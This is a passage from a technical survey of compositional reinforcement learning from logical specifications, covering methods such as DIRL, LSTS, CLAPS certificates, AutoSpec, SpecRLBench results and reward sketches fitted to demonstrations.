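- R-AVI, a hierarchical learner that plans over regions of states

R-AVI learned the version without the obstacle. None of the competitors learned the harder version, although most did reasonably well when the task was only to reach the top-left room or to choose between two rooms.

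On the 16-room map, the tasks were chains of segments. A segment is a trip to the diagonally opposite corner of a rectangle of rooms through either of the other two corners. The five specifications ranged from half a segment to four segments, and by the construction rules their graphs have 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 edges. No competitor got beyond the second specification, which was one full segment. DIRL also learned all five when many of the map's doors were blocked.

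The number of environment steps DIRL needed to reach a given success rate, including the steps used to train every edge policy, grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. Each additional segment adds four edges but doubles the number of routes, so a task of ten segments would have 40 edges and 1,024 routes. DIRL trains a policy for each edge at most once and never has to learn a whole route.

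The competing methods had longer episodes because they had to attempt the whole task in one run. The TLTL learner was still held back by its lack of memory, and SPECTRL by its lack of high-level planning. QRM and HRM split the problem but learn the high-level choices by trial and error instead of planning them. Jothimurugan and colleagues say this is the likely cause of the two methods' failure.

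R-AVI is the most informative comparison because it received DIRL's graph and also plans at the high level. It retrains its edge policies repeatedly from different starting distributions, but it still did not scale. A graph and a planner were therefore not enough, which supports DIRL's practice of training each edge policy once, from the states the agent will actually reach.

The third environment was Fetch, a simulated robot arm that has to move a block. Its state has 25 numbers, compared with two for the rooms. The basic task had four sub-tasks in sequence: bring the open gripper near the block, hold the block, lift it and take it to a target position. In one variant the target was fixed, and in another the arm had to choose between two pairs of targets after lifting the block. DIRL learned all three tasks, though it took longer on the one with the choice, and the competing methods were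 ineffective. These results show that the method can do more than move a point around a map, but the sequences are shorter than the longest ones in the rooms.

### Choosing which sub-task to practice

DIRL trains every edge that leaves a vertex it processes, and the user must set the length of that training in advance. If shelf B is behind a door that the robot can rarely open, DIRL still trains for the full length to reach it. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) proposed LSTS, an algorithm that divides training according to progress.

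LSTS has two levels, which the paper calls teacher and student. The teacher picks one of the sub-tasks that the agent can currently attempt. The student practices it for a short burst, much shorter than learning it would take, and the teacher updates its value for that sub-task:

Q(e) ← αg + (1 − α)Q(e)

Here g is the student's average return in the burst and α determines how quickly older results lose weight. The teacher usually picks the sub-task with the highest value and sometimes picks one at random. Once a policy's success rate passes a threshold and its returns stop improving, the teacher adds the sub-tasks that come next in the graph. To practice one of these, the agent first runs its learned policies to reach the right region.

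LSTS also discards sub-tasks that no longer matter. Once the delivery robot has reliable policies from the start to shelf B and from B to the dock, LSTS drops both edges through shelf A, since they lead only to the dock, which the robot can already reach. This makes LSTS faster, but it takes the first route that is good enough, whereas DIRL compares the success rates of the routes it has found.

Shukla and colleagues tested it on a grid where the agent had to pick up either of two keys, open a door and reach a goal while avoiding lava. They also gave DIRL the same rule for when to stop training a policy, to separate that rule's effect from the rest of the method. The averages over ten trials were:

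| Method | Interactions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTS | 2.72 million | 96% |
| DIRL with LSTS's stopping rule | 4.06 million | 95% |
| DIRL | 5.47 million | 94% |
| QRM | 50 million | 5% |

Three other methods did not succeed within 50 million interactions: learning from scratch, a teacher-student method that uses no automaton, and a method that gives larger rewards closer to the goal of a reward machine. LSTS needed half as many interactions as DIRL. The stopping rule accounts for about half of that saving, and choosing and discarding sub-tasks accounts for the rest. A variant of LSTS, in which the agent starts another sub-task as soon as it completes one instead of returning to the start, reduced the total to 2.45 million interactions.

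LSTS also needed about 2 million fewer interactions than the improved DIRL on a simulated wheeled robot, and about 500,000 fewer on a simulated arm. In a search-and-rescue task whose graph had 24 paths, LSTS reached 87% success after 8.61 million interactions. None of the other methods tested on that task exceeded 5%, but DIRL was not one of them.

The advantage may not carry over to larger maps. In later tests on a 100-room map in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, LSTS never completed the last sub-tasks because it spread its practice over too many edges. DIRL on its own leveled off at about 20% on randomized versions of the map.

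The same decomposition also helps transfer skills between tasks. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* presents DIBS, which trains on a few members of a family of similar tasks and learns a rule for how the network's weights should change from one task to the next. A single rule for a whole task could fail where the best route suddenly switches from one side to the other, so DIBS learns a separate rule for each reach-avoid sub-task and combines the resulting policies.

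### Proving a success rate

DIRL's bound relies on success rates that are estimated from sample runs rather than proven. CLAPS, the method in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), uses the same graph but proves a lower bound on the success rate for each edge. To do this, it needs a mathematical model of the environment, including the distribution of the random noise, while DIRL needs only a simulator.

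For each edge, CLAPS trains a policy together with a certificate, a function V that gives every state a number. The certificate has to meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in the region where the sub-task starts.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is a number greater than 1.
- Until the agent reaches the target, V falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step, wherever V is at most λ.

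A run starts with V at 1 or below, and V must rise to λ before the agent can be unsafe. Because V is nonnegative and falls on average, the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. V also cannot keep falling forever without becoming negative, so runs where it stays below λ must eventually reach the target. The policy therefore completes the sub-task safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, which is 90% for a certificate with λ = 10.

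The paper sharpens this bound. One step can raise V only by a limited amount, so a run needs at least N steps to become unsafe. If V also shrinks on average by a factor γ at each step, the bound becomes 1 − γᴺ/λ. For λ = 100 and values typical of the paper's test environment, this raises the proved probability from 99% to 99.87%.

CLAPS orders the vertices so that every edge points forward, then processes them in that order. For each edge into a vertex, it searches for the highest success probability it can prove, multiplies that probability by the bound for the edge's starting vertex, and keeps the best result. If a vertex's bound is already below the level the user asked for, CLAPS trains no policies for the edges out of it, because further multiplication can only lower the bound. The certificate covers every state in an edge's starting region, so the product is valid wherever in that region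 the previous policy arrives.

In the test, the agent had to cross a nine-room map from the bottom-left room to the top-right one without touching a wall, with random noise in every movement. An earlier certificate method, applied to the whole trip at once, could not prove anything, and the policy trained for the whole trip sometimes hit a wall. CLAPS divided the trip into room-to-room sub-tasks and proved bounds between 57.7% and 75.1% for nine of them, with a limit of four hours each. The best complete path had three sub-tasks, with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, and CLAPS proved a bound of 33.0% for the whole path.

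A guarantee of 33% is too weak for a robot that works near people. It is only a lower bound, though, and none of the plotted runs entered an unsafe area. The bound for each edge is conservative, and multiplying the bounds makes the overall guarantee even more conservative. To guarantee 90% over three edges, CLAPS would need a bound of about 96.5% on each.

Later work has made proofs at that level possible for single sub-tasks. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) verified reach-avoid tasks with probabilities of up to 99.9999%. Their certificate is a neural network, and a verifier checks it on a grid of states, using a limit on the network's steepness to cover the states in between. To prove 99.9999%, an ordinary certificate has to rise from 1 to a million between the start and the unsafe states,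 which requires an extremely fine grid. They use the logarithm of the certificate, which has to rise only from 0 to about 14, and compute tighter limits on the steepness. Three edges with that guarantee would give 99.9997% for a whole path, although their experiments cover only single tasks.

Separate certificates also help when part of the environment changes. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, consider a nine-room warehouse where one policy has a proved success rate of 88% between two rooms. If a third room changes in an unknown way, such as through a water spill, the old proof may no longer hold. They show that the certificate still proves a success rate of 1 − 1/m, up to its original level, where m is the certificate's lowest value in the changed room and must be at least 1. In the example, this lowers the guarantee from 88% to 70%, without any new training. The calculation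 took about a thousandth of the computation needed for a new certificate. Edges whose guarantees have not dropped can then form a new route through the graph.

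## Where learning by sub-task breaks down

Splitting a task into sub-tasks works best when the agent can learn each one independently. But each policy starts where the previous one stopped, and a policy trained only to finish its own sub-task may stop in a state that makes the next one harder. DIRL also relies on a shortest-path search whose costs are not fixed, a simulator that can return to earlier states, and predicates that describe the right regions.

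### The handover between sub-tasks

Suppose the pick-up region at shelf A has two halves. One half opens onto an aisle, and from there the dock policy succeeds 95% of the time. The other is a tight corner beside the walkway, and from there it succeeds 10% of the time. The robot could learn either of two shelf policies:

- A direct policy reaches the region on 98% of runs, but 90% of those runs end in the corner.
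- A careful policy reaches the region on 90% of runs and always stops on the aisle side.

After the direct policy, the dock policy succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.185, so the whole task succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.185 ≈ 0.18. With the careful policy, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86. DIRL trains the shelf policy to maximize success on its own edge, so it favors the direct one. DIRL still estimates the success probability of the whole path correctly, because it measures the dock policy from the states the robot actually reaches. But it never retrains the shelf policy, so when the estimate is low, it can only choose another route.

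Robots that chain separately trained skills have the same problem. In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated arm doing three kitchen jobs in a row, such as opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a bowl in a cabinet. The skills, learned by imitation, succeeded 79% of the time on average when tested alone. On the ten worst chains, 88.5% of runs completed the first skill, 34.3% the first two and 7.6% all three. Three independent skills with 79% success rates would all succeed about 49% of the time, so most of the loss came from the handovers. Over the whole benchmark, one handover reduced success by 45% in relative terms and two reduced it by 51%.

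To find the cause, Wagh and colleagues reset parts of the scene whenever a skill stalled. Resetting only the arm raised success from 9.8% to 13.2%, which is within the noise. Also resetting the drawers and other displaced objects raised it to 51.8%, about what would be expected from the skills' separate success rates. The object the next skill had to move was usually within about a centimeter of its normal position. The failures came mainly from side effects, such as a drawer left open.

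*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) proposes checking, when a skill ends, whether it reached its own goal and whether the next skill can start from the resulting state. A SPECTRL user could write the second check into the formula, as in "achieve (at_A ∧ clear_exit)". The direct policy would then succeed on its own edge in only 9.8% of runs, compared with 90% for the careful policy, so DIRL would favor the careful one. However, the user has to know in advance that the corner is a problem.

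Other remedies keep the goals unchanged. *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews several, including short transition policies that connect two skills and fine-tuning that makes each skill end where the next can start. Training every skill to accept a wider range of starting states is another option, but it does not scale to long chains. *SkillWeave* (2026) steers the end of each skill toward states where the next skill's demonstrations began. It compares only the positions of the robot's wrist, arm and hand, so it would not correct the open drawers that caused much of the trouble in Wagh and colleagues' tests.

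### Training each policy for what follows

A more general remedy is to reward a policy for where it stops. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, do this for agents that must be able to perform any sequence of sub-tasks from a fixed set. They treat training as a game in which an adversary picks the next sub-task each time the agent finishes one. Finishing in state s is then worth

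F(s) = the minimum of V(s, σ) over all possible next sub-tasks σ

where V(s, σ) is the reward the agent can expect from s onward if σ comes next. A policy receives F(s) in addition to the reward for its own sub-task. If driving to the dock is the only possible next step in the delivery example, stopping in the corner is worth 0.1 and stopping on the aisle side is worth 0.95. The direct policy then scores 0.18 and the careful one 0.86.

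Two learning algorithms, ROSAC and AROSAC, build on this idea. In ROSAC, the adversary usually picks the sub-task with the lowest estimated value but sometimes picks one at random. AROSAC trains all the policies in parallel over repeated rounds and adds the states where they finish to a shared pool of starting states. In one test, the agent had to pass through five rooms in a row, leaving each by a specified exit. In the other, a small simulated racing car had to complete 25 track segments. Both algorithms outperformed all four alternatives, and ROSAC did better than AROSAC.

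DAGGER, the most informative alternative, collects starting states the same way as AROSAC but does not credit a sub-task's policy for how well later sub-tasks go. It could not learn policies that completed long sequences. In the rooms environment, for example, the agent sometimes went out through the left half of an exit, which made the right-hand exit of the next room hard to reach. Training from the states where the agent arrives is therefore not enough, and DIRL does nothing else to handle the handover between sub-tasks.

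A single SPECTRL formula lets the agent choose among the edges that leave a vertex, so the worst case is too pessimistic and the minimum in F(s) should become a maximum. Another problem is that DIRL trains the shelf policy before any dock policy exists, so it has no values to pass back. It would need repeated rounds like AROSAC's, and would lose the advantage of training each edge only once.

Sub-tasks can also interact through what the agent carries. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (Xu and Fekri, 2024) describes a robot that must visit a red ball and then a blue one. There is a locked door along the way, and the key is in the room where the robot starts. A policy trained only to reach the red ball leaves the key behind, so the robot has to go back for it.

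The system handles SPECTRL tasks not seen in training. A planner predicts a compressed version of the state after each remaining sub-task. It passes this information back from the end of the task to the present, then picks the next sub-task and estimates the reward for the rest of the task. A second network chooses the movements, and it also looks ahead because its input includes a summary of the remaining sub-tasks.

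Xu and Fekri compared the system with LTL2Action, which gives a single policy the whole remaining formula, and with a method that learns each sub-task separately. The system learned faster than LTL2Action and generally earned more reward than the separate policies, though the separate policies did best in one simple environment with few interactions between sub-tasks. Removing the summary of later sub-tasks from the movement network slowed learning and reduced reward.

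### Costs that depend on the route

DIRL's search has a related weakness, because the cost of an edge depends on the route taken to it. Suppose the delivery robot must continue from the dock to a charging bay. In the earlier example, the route through shelf A reaches the dock with probability 0.72 and the route through shelf B with probability 0.475, so DIRL keeps the route through A. But suppose robots coming from A stop on the far side of the dock, from which the trip to the bay succeeds half the time, while robots coming from B stop on the near side, from which it succeeds 95% of the time:

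- Through A: 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.36
- Through B: 0.475 × 0.95 ≈ 0.45

DIRL returns the worse route because it trains the policy for the last edge only once, from the states that robots reach through A. It never learns that arriving through B would have been better. Giving each route its own copy of every vertex would solve this, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of choices. CLAPS certificates avoid the problem by covering every state in a region, but they prove much lower bounds.

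A single fixed route can also be the wrong choice even when the search works perfectly. Suppose the robot starts near shelf A on half of its runs and near shelf B on the rest, and completes the task 90% of the time through the nearer shelf but only 30% of the time through the other. Either fixed route succeeds 60% of the time, while choosing the shelf after seeing the starting position would succeed 90% of the time. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the DIRL paper and leave it to future work. Xu and Fekri's planner can handle such cases because it chooses each sub-task based on the current state.

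### Compounding errors

Long chains need very reliable steps even when the handovers between sub-tasks go well. If an agent succeeds at each of twenty sub-tasks 95% of the time, it completes the whole chain on only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of runs. To complete 90% of runs, it would have to succeed at each sub-task about 99.5% of the time. DIRL's longest task on the 16-room map had only eight sub-tasks on any one route.

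Retrying helps only if a failed attempt leaves the world in a state where a second one can work. If the agent could notice each failure and try once more with the same chance of success, each step would succeed 99.75% of the time and the chain of twenty about 95% of the time. On the kitchen chains, however, returning the arm to its home position and retrying raised success only from 7.6% to 12.9%.

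Wagh and colleagues did better with a system that uses camera images to detect a lack of progress, runs a learned policy to restore the scene, and then resumes the skill. It completed 26.5% of the chains. This approach can only undo side effects, since closing a drawer doesn't help when the next task is to put something in it. On a real arm, images from an external camera didn't indicate progress well, although the system still recovered from some failures.

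### Returning to earlier states

DIRL starts each edge's training runs from recorded states, so it needs a simulator that can load them. Researchers still make this assumption. The method in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) saves the full simulator state at the end of each successful run of a skill and can draw the next skill's starting states at random from these saved states.

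A physical robot cannot jump to a saved state. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest that it could run its learned policies from the beginning until it reaches the right region, and start again if it fails on the way. LSTS already reaches new sub-tasks by running learned policies. Reaching a sub-task this way takes more attempts as the chain gets longer. If the robot succeeds at each sub-task 95% of the time, it needs an average of about 33 attempts at earlier sub-tasks for each chance to practice the twentieth. After every failure, someone or something also has to put the robot and the parcels back.

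### Wrong or coarse predicates

All of these methods take the predicates as given. If the test for "at the dock" becomes true two meters before the dock, DIRL can learn a policy that stops two meters short and still has a high measured success rate. A predicate can also be accurate but too coarse to be useful, because it includes states from which the agent cannot continue.

AutoSpec, introduced in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* in December 2025, looks for coarse predicates and tightens them. In the paper's opening example, an agent must reach a goal through a middle region, part of which is a trap it cannot leave. Any run that enters the trap fails, though the formula looks reasonable because there is a path from the middle region to the goal. AutoSpec uses sample runs to find the bad starting states and removes the trap from the region.

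AutoSpec works alongside a learner such as DIRL. When an edge's policy has a success rate below the user's threshold, AutoSpec tries four changes in order and keeps the first that brings the edge above the threshold:

1. SeqRefine shrinks the target region to the part that sample runs reached, and marks the area around the ends of unsafe runs as off limits.
2. AddRefine inserts a waypoint based on the midpoints of successful runs.
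3. PastRefine draws a flat boundary between the starting states of successful and failed runs, and keeps the successful side.
4. OrRefine adds a detour through another vertex that already has an edge to the target.

At shelf A, PastRefine could cut the corner out of the pick-up region. This would have the same effect as adding "clear_exit" to the formula, but the user would not need to know about the corner.

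The paper proves that all four changes are sound, meaning that any trajectory that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the original. The first three only make the task stricter, and a detour must obey the safety constraint of the edge it replaces. AutoSpec therefore cannot raise the success rate by making the task easier. A sound change can still be useless, because a specification that no trajectory satisfies is also sound, so AutoSpec has to train a policy to find out whether each change helps. It also cannot correct a region that is too small or in the wrong place, because every new specification stays within the original one.

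Nine-room tests with DIRL isolated individual problems:

| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal region includes a blocked room | SeqRefine | 15% | 85% |
| Shortest way uses a dangerous narrow passage | SeqRefine | 30% | 75% |
| Trip is too long for one policy | AddRefine | 20% | 90% |
| Goal is unreachable from some starting states | PastRefine | 40% | 80% |

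On a 100-room map, AutoSpec raised DIRL's success rate from nearly zero to about 60%. When the walls and regions were random, the rate rose from about 20% to 50–60%, and the average running time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec could not help LSTS, which never completed the last edges of the 100-room map and so produced no data from which to compute better regions. AutoSpec is therefore of little use on a sub-task unless the learner sometimes completes it.

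The plotted success rates are products of the success rates of separate edges, not the share of whole runs that succeeded. In the nine-room tests, the runs for each edge start from positions sampled in its source region. If the previous policy tends to stop in one part of that region, the product may be far from the success rate of the policies run in sequence, as it would be for the delivery robot that usually stops in the corner.

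### Tasks that still defeat current methods

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, April 2026) compares five methods that train one policy to follow many specifications, including ones not used in training. The specifications are written in linear temporal logic, which can also describe tasks that never end. The test environments are a grid of letters, a floor with colored zones and a robot arm. The comparison leaves out DIRL because it has to be retrained for each new formula.

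These are the success rates for a simple robot on the floor with colored zones. The unseen formulas were generally longer than the familiar ones.

| Method | What guides the policy | Familiar formulas | Unseen formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The remaining formula | 58% | 4% |
| GCRL-LTL | Subgoals chosen by a graph search | 85% | 63% |
| RAD-embeddings | A summary of the task's automaton | 92% | 69% |
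| DeepLTL | A summary of the subgoals ahead | 84% | 71% |
| GenZ-LTL | The current subgoal only | 98% | 96% |

GenZ-LTL also did best on the letter grid and the arm, with success rates of 94% and 100% on unseen formulas. GenZ-LTL and the benchmark come from the same research group, though Guo and colleagues used the official code for all five methods and gave them the same policy network sizes and amount of training.

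GenZ-LTL's lead seems to conflict with Xu and Fekri's case for looking ahead. A policy that takes the whole remaining task as input can prepare for later steps, but a new formula gives it an unfamiliar input, whereas a policy that receives only the current subgoal still gets familiar ones. This probably explains GenZ-LTL's lead, since the zones have few of the traps and locked doors that make looking ahead worthwhile. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar result for real robots. On 13 new tasks of two to five steps, a system that ran one sub-task at a time, and was trained on a broad range of starting states, made more progress than a model fine-tuned on full instructions.

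On the letter grid, the success rates of LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL fell as the number of subgoals rose from two to ten. When the robot had to avoid more letters on the way to each subgoal, even GenZ-LTL's success rate fell, although it still broke the rules much less often than the other methods.

Endless tasks are harder to do safely than finite ones. When the robot had to keep returning to two colored zones without ever entering two others, GCRL-LTL broke the rule on 46% of runs, DeepLTL on 34% and GenZ-LTL on 4%. On the unseen finite tasks, the rates were 11%, 13% and 1%. SPECTRL cannot express an endless task because it has no loops.

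More realistic bodies and sensors also reduced success rates. The rates fell when Guo and colleagues replaced the simple robot with a wheeled car and then with a four-legged walker, and again when they replaced distance readings with camera images. They also fell when vision was limited, when zones moved, and when rules applied to the whole arm instead of just the gripper.

Guo and colleagues tested teams of robots with policies trained for a single robot, and ignored collisions. The teams did worse than single robots. When the robots had to be in specified zones at the same time, GCRL-LTL succeeded in 44% of runs, DeepLTL in 51% and GenZ-LTL in 69%. None of the three methods can handle tasks in which one robot must wait for another to finish part of its job, because a robot using them has no information about what the others are doing.

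## Reward programs with missing values learned from demonstrations

SPECTRL's compiler calculates rewards by a fixed rule, so the user cannot choose how much each stage of a task is worth. A reward program lets its author choose. It is a function that takes a trajectory and returns a reward for each step. Because it receives the whole trajectory, it can count events and check what happened earlier, so it can score tasks as different as deliveries and invented games. It can also contain arbitrary code, which makes some questions about it undecidable.

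A designer writing a reward program usually knows which events matter but not how many points each should earn. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li (2021) let the designer write a reward sketch, a reward program with holes (written ?₁, ?₂ and so on) in place of the unknown values. An algorithm then fills the holes using an expert's demonstrations. The idea comes from program synthesis, where a programmer writes the outline of a program and a tool completes it.

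### The key-dropping loop

Zhou and Li's first example is Door-Key, a task from a collection of small grid worlds called MiniGrid. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square, and it sees at most a 7×7 area in front of it. The environment's default reward pays only for reaching the goal. The sketch responds to five events:

| Latest event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal | ?₁ |
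| Unlock the door | ?₂ |
| Close the door | ?₃, or 0 once these penalties would outweigh ?₂ |
| Pick up the key | ?₄, or 0 if the agent has already unlocked the door |
| Drop the key | ?₅, or 0 if the agent has already unlocked the door |

Closing the door wastes a move, but the penalty for it is limited because an untrained agent that repeatedly loses points this way may learn to avoid the door altogether.

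Poorly chosen values can ruin this sketch. Suppose that picking up the key pays 0.5, dropping it costs 0.2 and reaching the goal pays 1. Each time the agent picks up the key and drops it again, it gains 0.3. Ten repetitions earn 3, more than the goal is worth, so the agent does better by playing with the key than by finishing the task. The designer can rule out this loop without choosing either number, by adding a constraint on the two holes:

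?₄ + ?₅ ≤ 0

If picking up the key gives a reward of 0.5, dropping it must now give a penalty of at least 0.5. Even with discounting, an agent that holds the key gains nothing by dropping it and picking it up again, because the penalty comes first and the later reward is discounted to slightly less than the penalty. Potential-based shaping satisfies the same inequality automatically. If holding the key has a potential of 0.5 and not holding it has a potential of 0, picking it up gives a reward of 0.5γ and dropping it gives a penalty of 0.5.

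Other constraints in the Door-Key sketch require the reward for reaching the goal to be at least as large as any other, rank the reward for unlocking the door second, and forbid a positive reward for closing it. Such constraints exclude values that the designer knows to be bad, but they don't identify good ones. Setting all five holes to zero satisfies every constraint, yet an agent would learn nothing from the resulting program.

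Good reward values also depend on the environment. Zhou and Li describe a task that an agent can finish directly or through an intermediate event. If the intermediate event is easy to trigger but rarely leads to the finish, rewarding it can keep the agent there for much of its training. To set the reward well, a designer needs to know how likely each of these steps is. Demonstrations supply some of this information because they show which route an expert takes.

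### Fitting the holes to demonstrations

The method assumes that the expert's behavior is optimal for some way of filling the holes. To compare a candidate program with the demonstrations, Zhou and Li turn it into a probability distribution over trajectories:

p(τ | l) = p(τ) exp(l(τ)) / Z

Here l is the sketch with its holes filled, and l(τ) is the total reward it gives to trajectory τ. The factor p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory before rewards influence the agent's choices, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each extra point of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

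With the faulty values above and no reward for unlocking the door, the run with ten repetitions earns 3 and a run straight to the goal earns 1.5. If the two runs are otherwise equally likely, the program makes the repetitive run e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as likely as the direct one. An expert's demonstrations contain no such loops, so these values fit badly. Setting every hole to zero also fits badly, because reaching the goal is then no more likely than it would be by chance.

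A few demonstrations are not enough to estimate the expert's full distribution. The method therefore trains a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. It uses a neural network f that also assigns a reward to each step, and combines this with the program's reward lₜ for the same step:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + exp(lₜ))

D is the estimated probability that the step came from the expert. Training the discriminator raises f on the expert's steps and lowers it on the agent's. The search for hole values instead looks for a program that makes the discriminator misclassify both kinds of step. If f and lₜ are equal, D is ½, which is no better than guessing.

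Neural networks learn by following a gradient, which measures how a small change in each number would change the result. The program has no useful gradient for some of its holes. Suppose ?₂ is 0.5 and ?₃ is −0.1, so the first five door closings each get a penalty of 0.1 and the sixth gets none. Raising ?₂ to 0.55 leaves this rule unchanged, but at 0.6 the sixth closing also gets the penalty. The gradient through this condition is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it can't guide the search.

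Zhou and Li train a sampler, a neural network that outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over hole values. In each round they draw 16 sets of values, score the resulting programs by how well they fool the discriminator, and shift the distribution toward the sets that scored well. This update uses the gradient of the sampler's probabilities, so the program doesn't need to be differentiable. To save time, they run slow operations, such as counting past events, once per trajectory and reuse the results for all 16 programs.

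Scoring a program calls for trajectories from its own distribution, but the only new trajectories available come from the agent's current policy. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by giving each trajectory the weight

w(τ) = exp(l(τ)) / π(τ)

where π(τ) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gave to the actions in τ. Suppose one trajectory has a total reward of 1 and a policy probability of 0.2, and another has a total reward of 2 and a policy probability of 0.05. Their weights are about 14 and 148, so the second accounts for 92% of the score. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, so the method does not need a model of the environment. The same batch of trajectories can score every candidate program.

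Zhou and Li add a very large penalty whenever the mean of the normal distribution over values violates a constraint. They could not give invalid values a probability of zero, because a normal distribution gives every range of values some probability. Individual samples can still be invalid, but the agent trains only on the program that uses the mean values. As the agent improves, it produces new trajectories for the next round of fitting.

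### Results on small and large mazes

Zhou and Li tested the method on three MiniGrid tasks, with ten demonstrations for each. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to search several rooms for a key and use it to reach a ball in a locked room. ObstructedMaze is harder because most rooms are locked, the keys are inside boxes and balls block the doors. The table shows how far they could reduce the number of demonstrations with little effect, and the larger maps on which they reused the fitted programs.

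| Task | Holes | Demonstrations needed | Fitted on | Reused on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door-Key | 5 | 1 | 8×8 map | 16×16 map |
| KeyCorridor | 8 | 1 | Smallest map | Two larger maps |
| ObstructedMaze | 12 | 6 | 2 rooms | 9 rooms |

On ObstructedMaze, performance fell sharply with fewer than six demonstrations, which Zhou and Li suggest may reflect the complexity of the task. On both small and large maps of all three tasks, agents trained with the fitted programs reached high returns in fewer steps than those trained with the default reward. The KeyCorridor program rewards only a limited number of door openings, so it should transfer only to maps with a similar number of doors.

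GAIL and GAN-GCL, two older methods that learn from demonstrations without a sketch, stayed close to zero on Door-Key. This comparison provides little evidence about the fitting method, because the sketch gave Zhou and Li's agent a description of the task that the other agents lacked.

A better test of the fitting keeps the sketch but fills its holes with random values that satisfy the constraints. On the large Door-Key map, three such programs trained agents faster than the default reward did, though the fitted program was faster still. On a larger KeyCorridor map, agents trained with random valid values needed more steps than agents trained with the default reward. In the nine-room maze, they did about as well at first, but their returns tended to fall later in training. So a designer who writes a sensible sketch and guesses the values can do worse than one who rewards only the goal.

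The constraints helped too. Without them, the method needed about as many steps on Door-Key as training with the default reward. On KeyCorridor, Zhou and Li dropped the constraints that compare values with one another and kept only those on each value's sign. The agent still learned faster than with the default reward, but training was less stable.

### Symbolic reward machines

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) presents the next version of the method, which puts the holes in an automaton. It extends reward machines so that each transition has a condition and a reward, either of which can contain holes and depend on the whole trajectory. The Door-Key machine has separate states for before and after the agent unlocks the door, so it doesn't have to search the history to check whether the agent has already unlocked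 it.

In an experiment on KeyCorridor, agents trained with an ordinary reward machine and hand-picked values achieved nothing in five million steps. Zhou and Li then added counters for events such as opening a door, and agents trained with the same values made progress. Changing two values by hand improved the results further, and fitting all eight to demonstrations gave the best results.

The counters let the machine give part of a reward early. Suppose finding the key is worth 1 and opening a door on the way is worth 0.2. An agent that earns the door reward three times gets only 0.4 for finding the key, so its total is still 1. This rewards exploration sooner without making it worthwhile to keep opening doors.

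The new fitting method's discriminator uses a neural reward function, instead of the machine's rewards, to separate the expert's steps from the agent's. The method treats the neural rewards as noisy observations of the machine's rewards. The sampler looks for hole values that make these observations likely, which amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the two rewards at each step. Fitting the machine's rewards to the neural ones replaces the hard part of the earlier method, which was scoring programs on reweighted trajectories. The method also keeps the neural reward function close to the machine, which discourages it from learning distinctions that the machine cannot express.

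With this method, one demonstration was enough to reach the target average return on all three tasks, which was 0.7 on ObstructedMaze and 0.8 on the other two. Constraints mattered more than in the first set of experiments, since the method failed on KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze without them. Constraints on signs alone were enough to reach similar returns, and they led to faster learning on KeyCorridor. Zhou and Li suggest that the constraints comparing values had excluded some good settings.

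On a larger KeyCorridor map, training failed completely with random valid values, but with the fitted machine it reached high returns in about as many steps as with the default reward.

Zhou and Li designed three machines for ObstructedMaze, and the one that did best with two rooms did worst with nine. Whenever the agent unlocked a door, this machine reviewed the stored trajectory, cancelled the exploration rewards since the previous unlocking, and rewarded only the steps that had led to the open door. Zhou and Li think this left too few rewards in the larger maze. The demonstrations could not have revealed the problem because they came from the two-room maze.

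### What the values cannot repair

Fitting can only adjust the reward values of events that the sketch already contains. Suppose the delivery robot's sketch has holes for picking up, putting down and delivering a parcel, but none for entering the walkway. Even if the expert avoids the walkway in every demonstration and the discriminator learns to recognize the agent's runs by their crossings, no choice of the three values can penalize a crossing.

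Faulty event detectors are harder to notice. If the pick-up detector responds whenever the gripper closes, it is correct in every demonstration where the expert closes the gripper on a parcel. The fitted values can then match the demonstrations perfectly but still reward the agent for closing an empty gripper.

Some newer methods learn more of the machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* criticizes Zhou and Li for requiring the user to supply the structure. It uses the name "symbolic reward machine" for a different machine, whose conditions test the current state directly, without separate event detectors. Its learning algorithm, LSRM, starts with a one-state machine and compares the machine's rewards with the environment's. Whenever they differ, LSRM builds a new machine consistent with all the mismatched trajectories so far. LSRM needs an environment that already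 gives the correct reward, so it cannot supply a missing one. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) treats both the machine and its event detectors as unknown.

### Letting the structure change

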